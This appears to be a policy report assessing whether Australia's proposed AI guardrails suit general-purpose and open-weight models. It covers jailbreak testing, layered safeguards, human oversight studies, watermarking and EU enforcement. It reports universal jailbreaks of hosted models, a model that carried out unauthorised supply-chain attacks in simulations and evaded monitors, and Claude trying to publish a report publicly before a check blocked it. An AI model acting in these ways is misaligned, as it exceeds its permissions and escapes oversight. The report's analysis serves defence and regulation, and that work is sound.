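In 2025, several AI companies tested whether their new models could help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not prove that the models could, but the companies could not rule out meaningful help, so they added safeguards before release, according to Bengio and colleagues. A law could likewise require specified safeguards unless the developer can rule out a specified danger. Such a rule would not need a perfect test, because a weak test would leave more doubt and so lead to more protection, though it would not settle whether the safeguards work.

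*AISN #77* reported that, at the US government's request, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that its capabilities could be assessed (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The public launch was on 9 July 2026. Cheating had disrupted METR's evaluation of this model family, so the delay did not bring certainty, but it gave people a chance to find serious problems while few outsiders had access.

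Imperfect tests can still be useful because a bad result can be strong evidence of danger, even though a clean result is only weak evidence of safety. A developer can act on a bad result even if the tests missed ten other problems. This argument fails if a clean result makes people careless. For example, a hospital might skip its own trial because a model has a certificate, and its patients could then be worse off than if the model had none. A certificate should therefore list the kinds of task tested, the number of runs and the failures, so that the hospital can see whether the tests covered emergency patients.

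## Do a model's safeguards hold after release?

The best-protected hosted models now resist most attempts at misuse, and skilled attackers take longer than before to get past their safeguards. But expert testers still succeed, often within hours. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. The ten guardrails would have imposed the same duties for hosted and downloadable models.

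### The layers on a hosted model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several safeguards for the model, which runs on OpenAI's servers. If someone asks GPT-5.6 to help attack a hospital's computers, it may refuse, because OpenAI trained it to. If it starts to answer, classifiers that read its internal activity can pause the reply while another system checks it. A fast classifier also sorts conversations by topic and passes those about hacking or biology to a slower model, which can block the answer. If the user keeps trying, OpenAI may restrict or ban the account.

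No guardrail names any of these layers.

| Layer | What it does | Guardrail that would require it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | 2, if the developer considers it proportionate |
| Input and output filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | 2, on the same condition |
| Account checks | Reserve sensitive help for vetted users | 2, on the same condition |
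| Monitoring | Finds suspicious patterns across conversations | 4 in part, though mainly to check how the system performs |
| Withdrawal of access | Suspends a user or takes a model offline | 5 in part, since people must be able to intervene |

Several imperfect safeguards can provide strong protection together. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most severe biology requests, and the monitoring system missed 5.2% of high-risk biology content. If the two failed independently, about 0.3% of dangerous requests would produce an unsafe answer that the monitoring system missed (0.057 × 0.052 ≈ 0.003). The real figure could be much higher, because the two percentages come from different sets of requests and attackers look for requests that defeat both safeguards. The monitoring system also missed 19.4% of high-risk hacking content.

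### From ten minutes to seven hours

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. A universal jailbreak works for many kinds of harmful request, so an attacker doesn't need a new jailbreak for each one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found universal jailbreaks for every system the institute had tested.

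They were becoming harder to find, however. The institute tested two models, released six months apart, on requests about biological weapons. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the second's. That much work would probably deter a curious teenager but not a foreign intelligence service, which can assign an employee to the task for a day.

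Biological misuse is also one of the best-defended areas, and defences elsewhere improved much more slowly. More capable models were not reliably safer. In one public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in models' resistance to attack. AISI attributes the rest mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences. This is a good argument for a legal duty, since companies that have neglected their defences can improve them.

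In 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing GPT-5.6, often within hours, and these did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI had given the testers information that real attackers would not have, including the reasoning of its monitoring system. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported and released the model in July, although AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

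OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable under its own safety framework. It worries less about jailbreaks that work only once, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. This is reasonable, but the institute's jailbreaks also worked on long tasks. Guardrail 2 would also have let OpenAI decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

### GPT-6 Astra

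OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a large improvement. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of attacks and measured how often each model, without its usual filters, refused to help.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Hacking | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The older model's scores understate its everyday performance because OpenAI chose attacks designed to defeat earlier models. Astra's scores are more informative because half of the attacks came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so the model had not simply memorised the test.

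Even so, about one hacking attack in 12 (8.5%) succeeded against the model alone. If each attempt had that chance of success, independent of the others, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^20). Account checks matter because a filter assesses only one conversation at a time, while 19 failed attempts from the same account are a strong reason to suspend it.

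Outside tests also showed progress. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3%, down from 99%. Four private companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with hacking, and it added protections against them.

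Anthropic's Fable 5 has classifiers that pass hacking requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore did only about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, although the less restricted Mythos 5 is far better at developing attacks. Ordinary users get little of the newer model's extra hacking ability unless the classifiers fail.

Special access for defenders creates another weak point. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a working demonstration of a software flaw when it had standard safeguards, and 92% when it had the safeguards for approved users of one of OpenAI's programs for defenders. Someone who steals an approved account may not need a jailbreak. OpenAI lists stolen accounts among the threats it plans for, and it requires individual members of the program to turn on extra account security.

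A model that resists misuse can still malfunction. Astra behaved better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, but in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute it carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI now monitors Astra's actions and reasoning for signs of such behaviour when the model uses tools. The monitoring runs while Astra works, so damage may occur before the model can be stopped. For some kinds of connection, the monitoring can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation. Astra also sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when the company instructed it to.

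### Published weights

Refusal training is the only layer in the first table that is part of the model itself. The others depend on the developer's servers, so people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave them out. They can also remove the refusals by retraining the model. The chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) estimated that doing this to one powerful Chinese model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

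A developer can't fix or recall a copy of its model on someone else's computer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible for models with dangerous abilities. Safeguards hardly slowed the institute's hacking tests of two leading Chinese models. CAISI (2026) found that the safeguards of one of them, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help develop cyberattacks even before anyone had altered the model.

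For an open-weight model, several guardrails would therefore require things the developer can no longer do after release. The developer cannot monitor how people use the model, as guardrail 4 would require, and users can remove any means of intervention built in under guardrail 5. Safety then depends almost entirely on what the developer does before release.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a promising approach because it gives an attacker less to recover. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text related to biological threats. Their models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text and lost no measurable ability in other areas. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

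More recent evidence is less encouraging. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that filtering worked well on open-weight models of proteins and removed little beyond its target, but that the protection might not survive retraining. Hacking knowledge is also harder to filter out than knowledge of a particular family of biological viruses, because fixing a security flaw requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting it.

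### Four to seven months behind

The danger an open-weight model adds depends partly on how far it is behind the best hosted models. In July 2026 AISI put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched a February model on short tasks and one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. CAISI found a similar gap of four months in hacking and about six months overall.

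The gap gives defenders time to use the best hosted models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models without safeguards. Four months may be enough for a software company to repair a browser, but a hospital that needs a year to replace an old system will still be exposed.

The gap does not narrow with every release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did not fully take over the target program in any of 41 tests in July, while the strongest hosted models, without safeguards, did so in 20 on average. A month later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The comparison with Fable 5 may favor GLM-5.3, because if Z.ai tested the public version of Fable 5, the classifiers probably passed much of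 the work to Opus 4.8.

Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and delayed publishing its weights because of the hacking risk. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model, apparently GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China cite this finding without naming the developer, which may well compete with Z.ai. But they add that the US standards agency considered Z.ai's model the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

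In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a tool powered by a model from DeepSeek. Suspending an account would not have stopped a copy of the model running outside DeepSeek's own servers, though the attack might also have succeeded without an open-weight model.

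### Chinese models in American companies

The committees' report, published on 20 November 2026, is mainly about ordinary businesses. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash (a delivery firm) and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor) use Chinese models for customer service, coding and taking inventory. The committees found that such companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

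Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one.

That detail exposes a gap in guardrail 8, under which developers would tell deployers about a model's risks and deployers would report failures back. A deployer that downloads a model may never have had contact with its developer. Alibaba could publish a description of its model, but it doesn't know who to warn about a newly found fault, and a deployer may have no one to send a report to.

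The committees also warn that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from, so a company might buy software without knowing which model it contains. They compare this to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress had to fund a US$5 billion program to replace. The comparison has limits, since Airbnb's servers are in the United States and its copy of Qwen will keep working whatever Alibaba does. The committees treat Chinese models as a strategic threat, and their recommendations include building American alternatives. A model's nationality matters less for misuse, because an attacker can also strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model.

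### A start-up changes a model

Suppose an Australian start-up downloads a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. It retrains the model on 20,000 conversations between dental clinics and their patients, then sells it to clinics as a booking assistant. Who should be responsible for the model now?

The Australian definition counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources left open how large the change must be. If any retraining counted, the start-up would need to test the model for dangerous abilities, describe its training data and obtain a conformity assessment. It could describe the 20,000 conversations it added, but it has no way of knowing what was in the 15 trillion tokens used to train the original model.

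Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider, the EU's term for a developer, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The company's duties then cover only the modification. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of one of the EU's general compute thresholds.

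The original training took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so the line is at 2.1 × 10^24. If each conversation has 2,500 tokens, the start-up trains on 50 million tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^6) = 2.1 × 10^19 operations

This is 100,000 times less than it would take to make the start-up a provider of the model. The start-up would still be responsible for its booking assistant as a product.

The EU rule works well for this start-up but poorly when someone removes a model's safeguards. At US$2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, US$5,000 buys about 3.6 × 10^21 operations. That may be enough to remove a model's refusals, but the rule's threshold is almost 600 times higher.

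| Change to the model | Operations | Australian definition, read literally | EU guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain it on clinic conversations | 2.1 × 10^19 | Start-up becomes a developer | Start-up does not become a provider |
| Spend US$5,000 removing refusals | 3.6 × 10^21 | Whoever does it becomes a developer | That person does not become a provider |
| Train it on 6 trillion more tokens | 2.5 × 10^24 | Company becomes a developer | Company becomes a provider |

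The Australian definition covers too many people, while the EU threshold excludes small changes with large effects. But the EU threshold is easy to apply before training starts, and even a two-person start-up can do the calculation in a minute.

A better criterion would be what the change does to the model. This could also cover harmless projects, because retraining can weaken safeguards by accident. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even ordinary, harmless training data can make a model more likely to answer dangerous requests. The start-up should therefore run a short set of standard safety tests before and after retraining and be responsible for anything that gets worse. The original developer would remain responsible for faults already in the model. Anyone who deliberately removes safeguards and publishes the resulting model should have a developer's duties, however little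 computing it took.

Such a rule would work on companies that can be identified and located, but it would do little about an anonymous person who uploads a model from abroad with its safeguards removed.

### The case for publishing weights

The UK AI Security Institute lists several advantages of open-weight models. A hospital, for example, can run one on its own computers, so patient records never go to the developer. It can adapt the model to its own work, and nobody else can change or withdraw the model once the hospital has tested it.

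Open weights also let researchers examine a model's internal activity, which they usually can't do with a hosted model. This may reveal flaws that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. AISI uses open-weight models for some of its safety research.

Publishing model weights also supports competition. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated the average cost at US$12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and US$0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. A booking assistant may be affordable at the lower price but not at the higher one. If the law made publishing weights too risky, small companies would have to rely on a few large suppliers.

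Withholding weights may also protect less than it seems to, because someone with a capable AI agent can make a fairly close copy of a biology model without them. SecureBio tested whether agents could rebuild specialised biology models from published papers. A version of Astra without its usual refusals reached 83% of the original models' performance.

These arguments are strong for a model that can do little damage. They are weaker for one that can attack a hospital on its own, since a few users may cause harm that outweighs what thousands of others save. A fair duty would therefore depend on what the model can do once its safeguards are removed. Before publishing a capable model, the developer should itself remove the refusals, try to bring out the model's most dangerous abilities, and compare them with those of models that people can already download.

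Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, it tested them by training them to be as capable as possible in biology. It found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level, which was one of its reasons for releasing gpt-oss.

The comparison has a weakness, because each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and ten such steps could lead to a model that nobody would have agreed to publish at the start. The regulator would therefore also need a fixed limit on dangerous abilities, above which a developer must keep the weights private or at least delay publication while defenders prepare. Z.ai's delay shows that a staged release is possible, although a few weeks would not help a hospital that needs a year to prepare.

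Many of these developers are overseas, and an Australian regulator may have little power over them. It could more easily regulate local companies that host open-weight models for others, because they can add their own filters and account checks. The dental start-up might rent computing from such a host and get those protections without building them. Someone who runs a stripped copy on privately owned computers would get none of these protections, which is why the decision to publish matters so much.

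## Do oversight, notices and complaints work when a model has no fixed use?

Guardrails 5 to 8 rely on employees to spot bad decisions, customers to learn that AI was involved and complain, and companies to tell each other what went wrong. These duties can work well when a model makes one kind of decision about people, provided someone checks that staff catch errors. They work less well for an agent that takes thousands of actions, and AI labels do little to stop someone who wants to deceive.

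### A résumé screener

If a hospital uses AI to choose which applicants for a nursing job to interview, it is clear what all four duties require. A recruiter reviews the AI's recommendations, the hospital mentions the AI in its rejection email, an applicant can ask for the decision to be reconsidered, and the vendor tells the hospital about the AI's known weaknesses.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, uses a similar hiring system as an example. It starts by specifying the task, the risks (such as unfair discrimination) and the outcomes to measure (such as how well new employees perform). The hospital could probably do this quickly, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know the task, so it couldn't complete the first step.

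Even for the screener, the recruiter can't be relied on to catch mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents and finds that most research suggests people can't do what the policies ask. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often overrode risk scores, typically to detain people whose scores favored release. Explaining an algorithm's reasoning didn't reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong answers more.

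An agency can adopt a faulty system because a person is nominally in charge, and then blame that person, who had little say in how the system works. Green would require agencies to show that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm. Guardrail 5 would require qualified overseers, but no evidence that they catch errors.

### How many errors people catch

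*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested oversight of hiring with 528 people and 1,526 rounds of résumé screening. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Names and club memberships signalled the candidates' race, and the researchers had checked that their work histories were of similar quality. Without AI, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time.

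Because the candidates were about equally good, no single choice was clearly a mistake. The bias was in the pattern across many choices, which a recruiter who sees only a few shortlists can hardly notice. The hospital would do better to compare all its shortlists over a year, which is closer to the monitoring in guardrail 4 than to the oversight in guardrail 5.

Expertise makes people less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion, but it doesn't remove the risk. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

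Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many studies of automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine) used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker bias, or none. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed incorrect AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public.

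Oversight has also improved AI recommendations in recruiting. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports a gender-fairness score of 0.791 when recruiters reviewed the recommendations, compared with at most 0.699 for the recommendations alone. Recruiters who searched by hand scored 0.813. The fairest results seem to have come when recruiters looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

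The design of the interface also affects how well people catch a model's errors. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If accepting the screener's recommendation takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, hospital staff will probably accept a lot of recommendations.

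### An agent that takes thousands of actions

The usual approaches to oversight have a person approve each decision, watch for exceptions or review overall results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that they all assume a classifier whose output goes to a person. An agent instead takes a long series of steps, many of which nobody sees. If an agent takes 2,000 actions in a day, approving them at ten seconds each would take a person more than five and a half hours.

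The person supervising a model usually has other work to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how users who must work and supervise at the same time develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of how often people reject dangerous commands from Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands overall. The rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

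An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The results also show how little a human approver would have added to it:

| Who stopped the dangerous command? | Commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automated check | 137 |
| Only the automated check | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Using both human review and the automated check would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers had no data of their own to lose, so a developer with a real database at stake might read requests more carefully than they did. But Claude Code's actual users approve 97% of requests, which suggests that many of them approve out of habit, even if most requests are harmless.

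People also miss errors in an agent's finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

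A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a failed check, and only one of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. The numbers are small, but they fit with other evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some working developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

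Oversight may work better if people make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. A person could approve the plan and set limits in advance, while an automated check screens each action and refers doubtful ones to the person. Supervision can also help with shorter tasks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks, although supervising took a lot of attention.

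Guardrail 5 partly allows for this by permitting later review, but some actions can't be reversed. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website. An automated check blocked the attempt. If the only check had been a review the next morning, the reviewer could have deleted the page but not any copies that strangers had made. For irreversible actions, guardrail 5 should require a check beforehand, and accept an automated one if it works better than a person.

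### What a label can prove

A company can easily tell people that AI helped make a decision if it knows that AI was used, but with a general-purpose model it may not know. A recruiter at a hospital that has no résumé-screening tool can paste 50 résumés into a chatbot and ask for the best five without the applicants or the hospital's managers finding out.

Labelling AI-generated content is harder still. The first of the two main methods is to hide a watermark in the content. One text scheme, KGW, uses a secret key to split the possible next words into a "green" half and a "red" half at each step, and makes the model favour green words. A detector with the key then counts the green words.

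An ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 green words. If a text has 130, the odds of getting that many by chance are less than 1 in 50,000, so a model with the watermark almost certainly wrote it. If someone rewords the text and the count drops to 108, the detector can no longer distinguish it from ordinary text, because about one ordinary text in seven has at least that many.

Watermarks in images are sturdier. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), Google's SynthID-Image survives common edits more than 99% of the time, and another method survives even when the image is printed and photographed. Google's watermark for text needs long passages to work well. No watermark is secure against a determined attacker with full access to the system behind it.

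The second method is to attach a provenance record to the file. A camera or image generator records how it made the file and signs the record with a cryptographic key, so software can detect later tampering with the record. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies.

A signature shows that nobody has altered the record, but the record may have been false when it was signed. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes an attacker who feeds a fake video stream into a device, whose software then signs it as usual. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises the standard's promoters for overstating what it can do, since its designers never meant it to establish authenticity.

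Records also get lost. Social media platforms routinely strip them from uploaded files, and anyone who wants to deceive can remove them first. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that a missing record would be suspicious only if genuine content carried records. A watermark that links back to the lost record can help, an option the Department of Industry, Science and Resources mentioned in its 2024 paper.

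Under a "best efforts" duty, companies that want to comply would label much of their content, mainly images. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes current labelling as limited but growing. These labels would help a newspaper check a picture that a reader sent in good faith. But a propagandist would choose a generator that adds no labels, such as an open-weight model with the watermark switched off. People used to seeing labels might then be more likely to believe a fake without one.

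### One nurse's complaint

Suppose the hospital's screener rejects Mei, a nurse with ten years' experience. A small company in Sydney built the screener on an American general-purpose model, which tends to undervalue overseas qualifications. Under the guardrails, her complaint would go through up to five steps:

1. The hospital tells Mei that AI informed the decision.
2. She complains to the hospital under guardrail 7. A recruiter reads her application and invites her to an interview.
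3. The hospital tells the Sydney company, but only if it considers the rejection an adverse incident or a significant failure of the model. It may well regard it as one odd result.
4. The Sydney company, which is also a deployer of the American model, passes the report on under the same condition.
5. The American developer receives the report, but nothing in guardrail 8 requires it to investigate, reply or warn its other customers.

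The process works for Mei at step 2, but for everyone else it stops at step 5 or earlier. Guardrail 7 does not require the developer to handle complaints, so other employers' screeners may go on rejecting nurses like her. The developer is the only company that could receive similar reports from 50 employers and recognise a pattern. Requiring it to investigate repeated reports and tell all affected deployers would fill much of this gap. Deployers could also send copies of their reports to an Australian regulator, in case the developer ignores them.

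Green's more basic objection is that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed. Many lack the time or knowledge to use it, and a correction may come too late. The hospital may have filled the job by the time it reconsiders Mei's application.

Some victims would have nobody to complain to. If a man uses a downloaded model to make a fake nude of a colleague, he is probably not a deployer, because he isn't providing a product or service. If he used a commercial app, she could complain to the company behind it, but she would first have to find out which app it was. A watermark might tell her, so labels could help her whether or not anyone believed the image was real.

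### What developers disclose

Under guardrail 8, the hospital would rely on developers for much of what it needs to know. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 kinds of information they could make public. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four others averaged 36.

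Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several items harder to satisfy and added new companies, which may explain part of the drop. But some developers did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the best scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Publishing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which publish weights, averaged only 30.

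The table compares what the hospital would want to know with what Wan and colleagues found. The last column is this report's own assessment.

| What the hospital wants to know | What developers disclosed in 2025 | What the hospital could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Whose résumés and careers the training data reflects | Very little; training data was among the most secretive topics | Test the screener on its own past applications |
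| How the model did in risk tests | Usually some results, but often too little detail to repeat the tests | Run a few tests of its own |
| Whether the model had seen the test questions in training | No company disclosed this adequately | Write new questions |
| What has gone wrong for other users | Very little; use and impact were also among the most secretive topics | Ask other hospitals |

The hospital could therefore assess the risk of its own screener fairly well, because the screener has one task and the hospital has old applications to test it on. It couldn't assess the model's risks in general, but it wouldn't need to for this purpose. The Sydney company would find this harder if it sells the same model to schools, banks and hospitals, because it would need separate test cases for each.

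The index covers only public information, so a large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement. Guardrail 8 could require such disclosure, although its protection for trade secrets gives developers a reason to withhold training data. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses, which lends some support to the University of Sydney's hope that deployers can use their buying power, if they choose suppliers for their openness. At the other extreme, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney share no information about their models' training data, risks or safeguards. A hospital that had to comply with guardrail 8 could reasonably refuse to buy from them.

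### Testing the overseers

Many uses of general-purpose models are in ordinary decision systems, such as screeners, loan assistants and tools that sort insurance claims. Guardrails 5 to 8 suit these systems whether or not the model inside is general-purpose.

Guardrail 5's weakness is that it doesn't require anyone to measure whether oversight works. Airports test baggage screeners by using software to insert images of weapons into the X-ray scans of ordinary bags and counting how many the screeners catch. The hospital could test its recruiters similarly by adding a few fictitious applications with deliberately bad recommendations each month. If recruiters caught only one in ten, the hospital would have to change the process or stop relying on them as a safeguard.

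Showing people their results may also improve their performance. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, after the first three tasks, participants saw how their code had done. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before seeing these results and 51% afterwards, though practice may explain some of the gain. The developer of a general-purpose model can't plant errors in tasks it doesn't know about, so whoever chose the task has to run this kind of test.

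## What have binding rules in other countries achieved?

Laws in the EU and California now require the largest AI developers to disclose information they used to share voluntarily. Nobody has yet shown that these laws have made serious harm less likely. As of 6 December 2026, no frontier developer was publicly known to have been fined under a law written for frontier models. The clearest case that year of a government taking frontier models off the market relied on American export controls rather than a safety law.

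### The EU's two lists of duties

The EU AI Act influenced the Australian proposal, but it does not apply its full set of duties to every general-purpose model. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's official text, requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires developers to make a model safer, and those who release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip the documentation and the explanation unless the model belongs to the most capable group.

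The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, regards a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video, according to the law firm Steptoe. This threshold is low; training Meta's 8-billion-parameter model of 2024 took about seven times as many operations.

A longer list applies to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model. *Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires the developers of these models to:

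- evaluate them, including by adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

Article 55's duties on incidents and cybersecurity would have filled two of the gaps in Australia's ten guardrails. But the article, like the guardrails, sets no level of risk at which a company must withhold a model.

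### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is short and leaves unclear what counts as enough testing. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), written by independent experts, adds detail in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk.

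The safety chapter comes closer than the Act to limiting the release of models. A company that signs it must decide in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, and proceed with a model only if its risk is within that limit. The company must also specify which kinds of attacker its security is meant to stop, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and send the AI Office a report on each model. Deadlines for reporting incidents run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. But each company chooses its own limit, so two signatories could accept very different levels of risk.

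The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The list includes no Chinese developers, not even the companies behind DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM, which are some of the most capable open-weight models.

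Companies can choose whether to sign, but those that don't must still show the Commission that they meet their duties in some other way. Bertuzzi expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. This gives companies a reason to sign, and perhaps gives the Commission a reason to check signatories less closely.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained while the package was still being negotiated.

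As a result, the Act's duties for model developers start more than two years before its duties for high-risk uses. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so a hospital in Lyon that screens nurses' résumés with AI will have no high-risk duties until December 2027, while the developer of the model inside the screener has had duties since August 2025. This order does little for a nurse who loses a job to a biased screener in the meantime, though supporters of rules for models might welcome it.

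The package also added to the Act a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The ban depends on what a system produces, so it can apply even to a small image generator that falls below a compute threshold.

### Four months of European enforcement

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and test a model itself. *Article 93* also lets it ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

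A recall would work well on a hosted model but do little about downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

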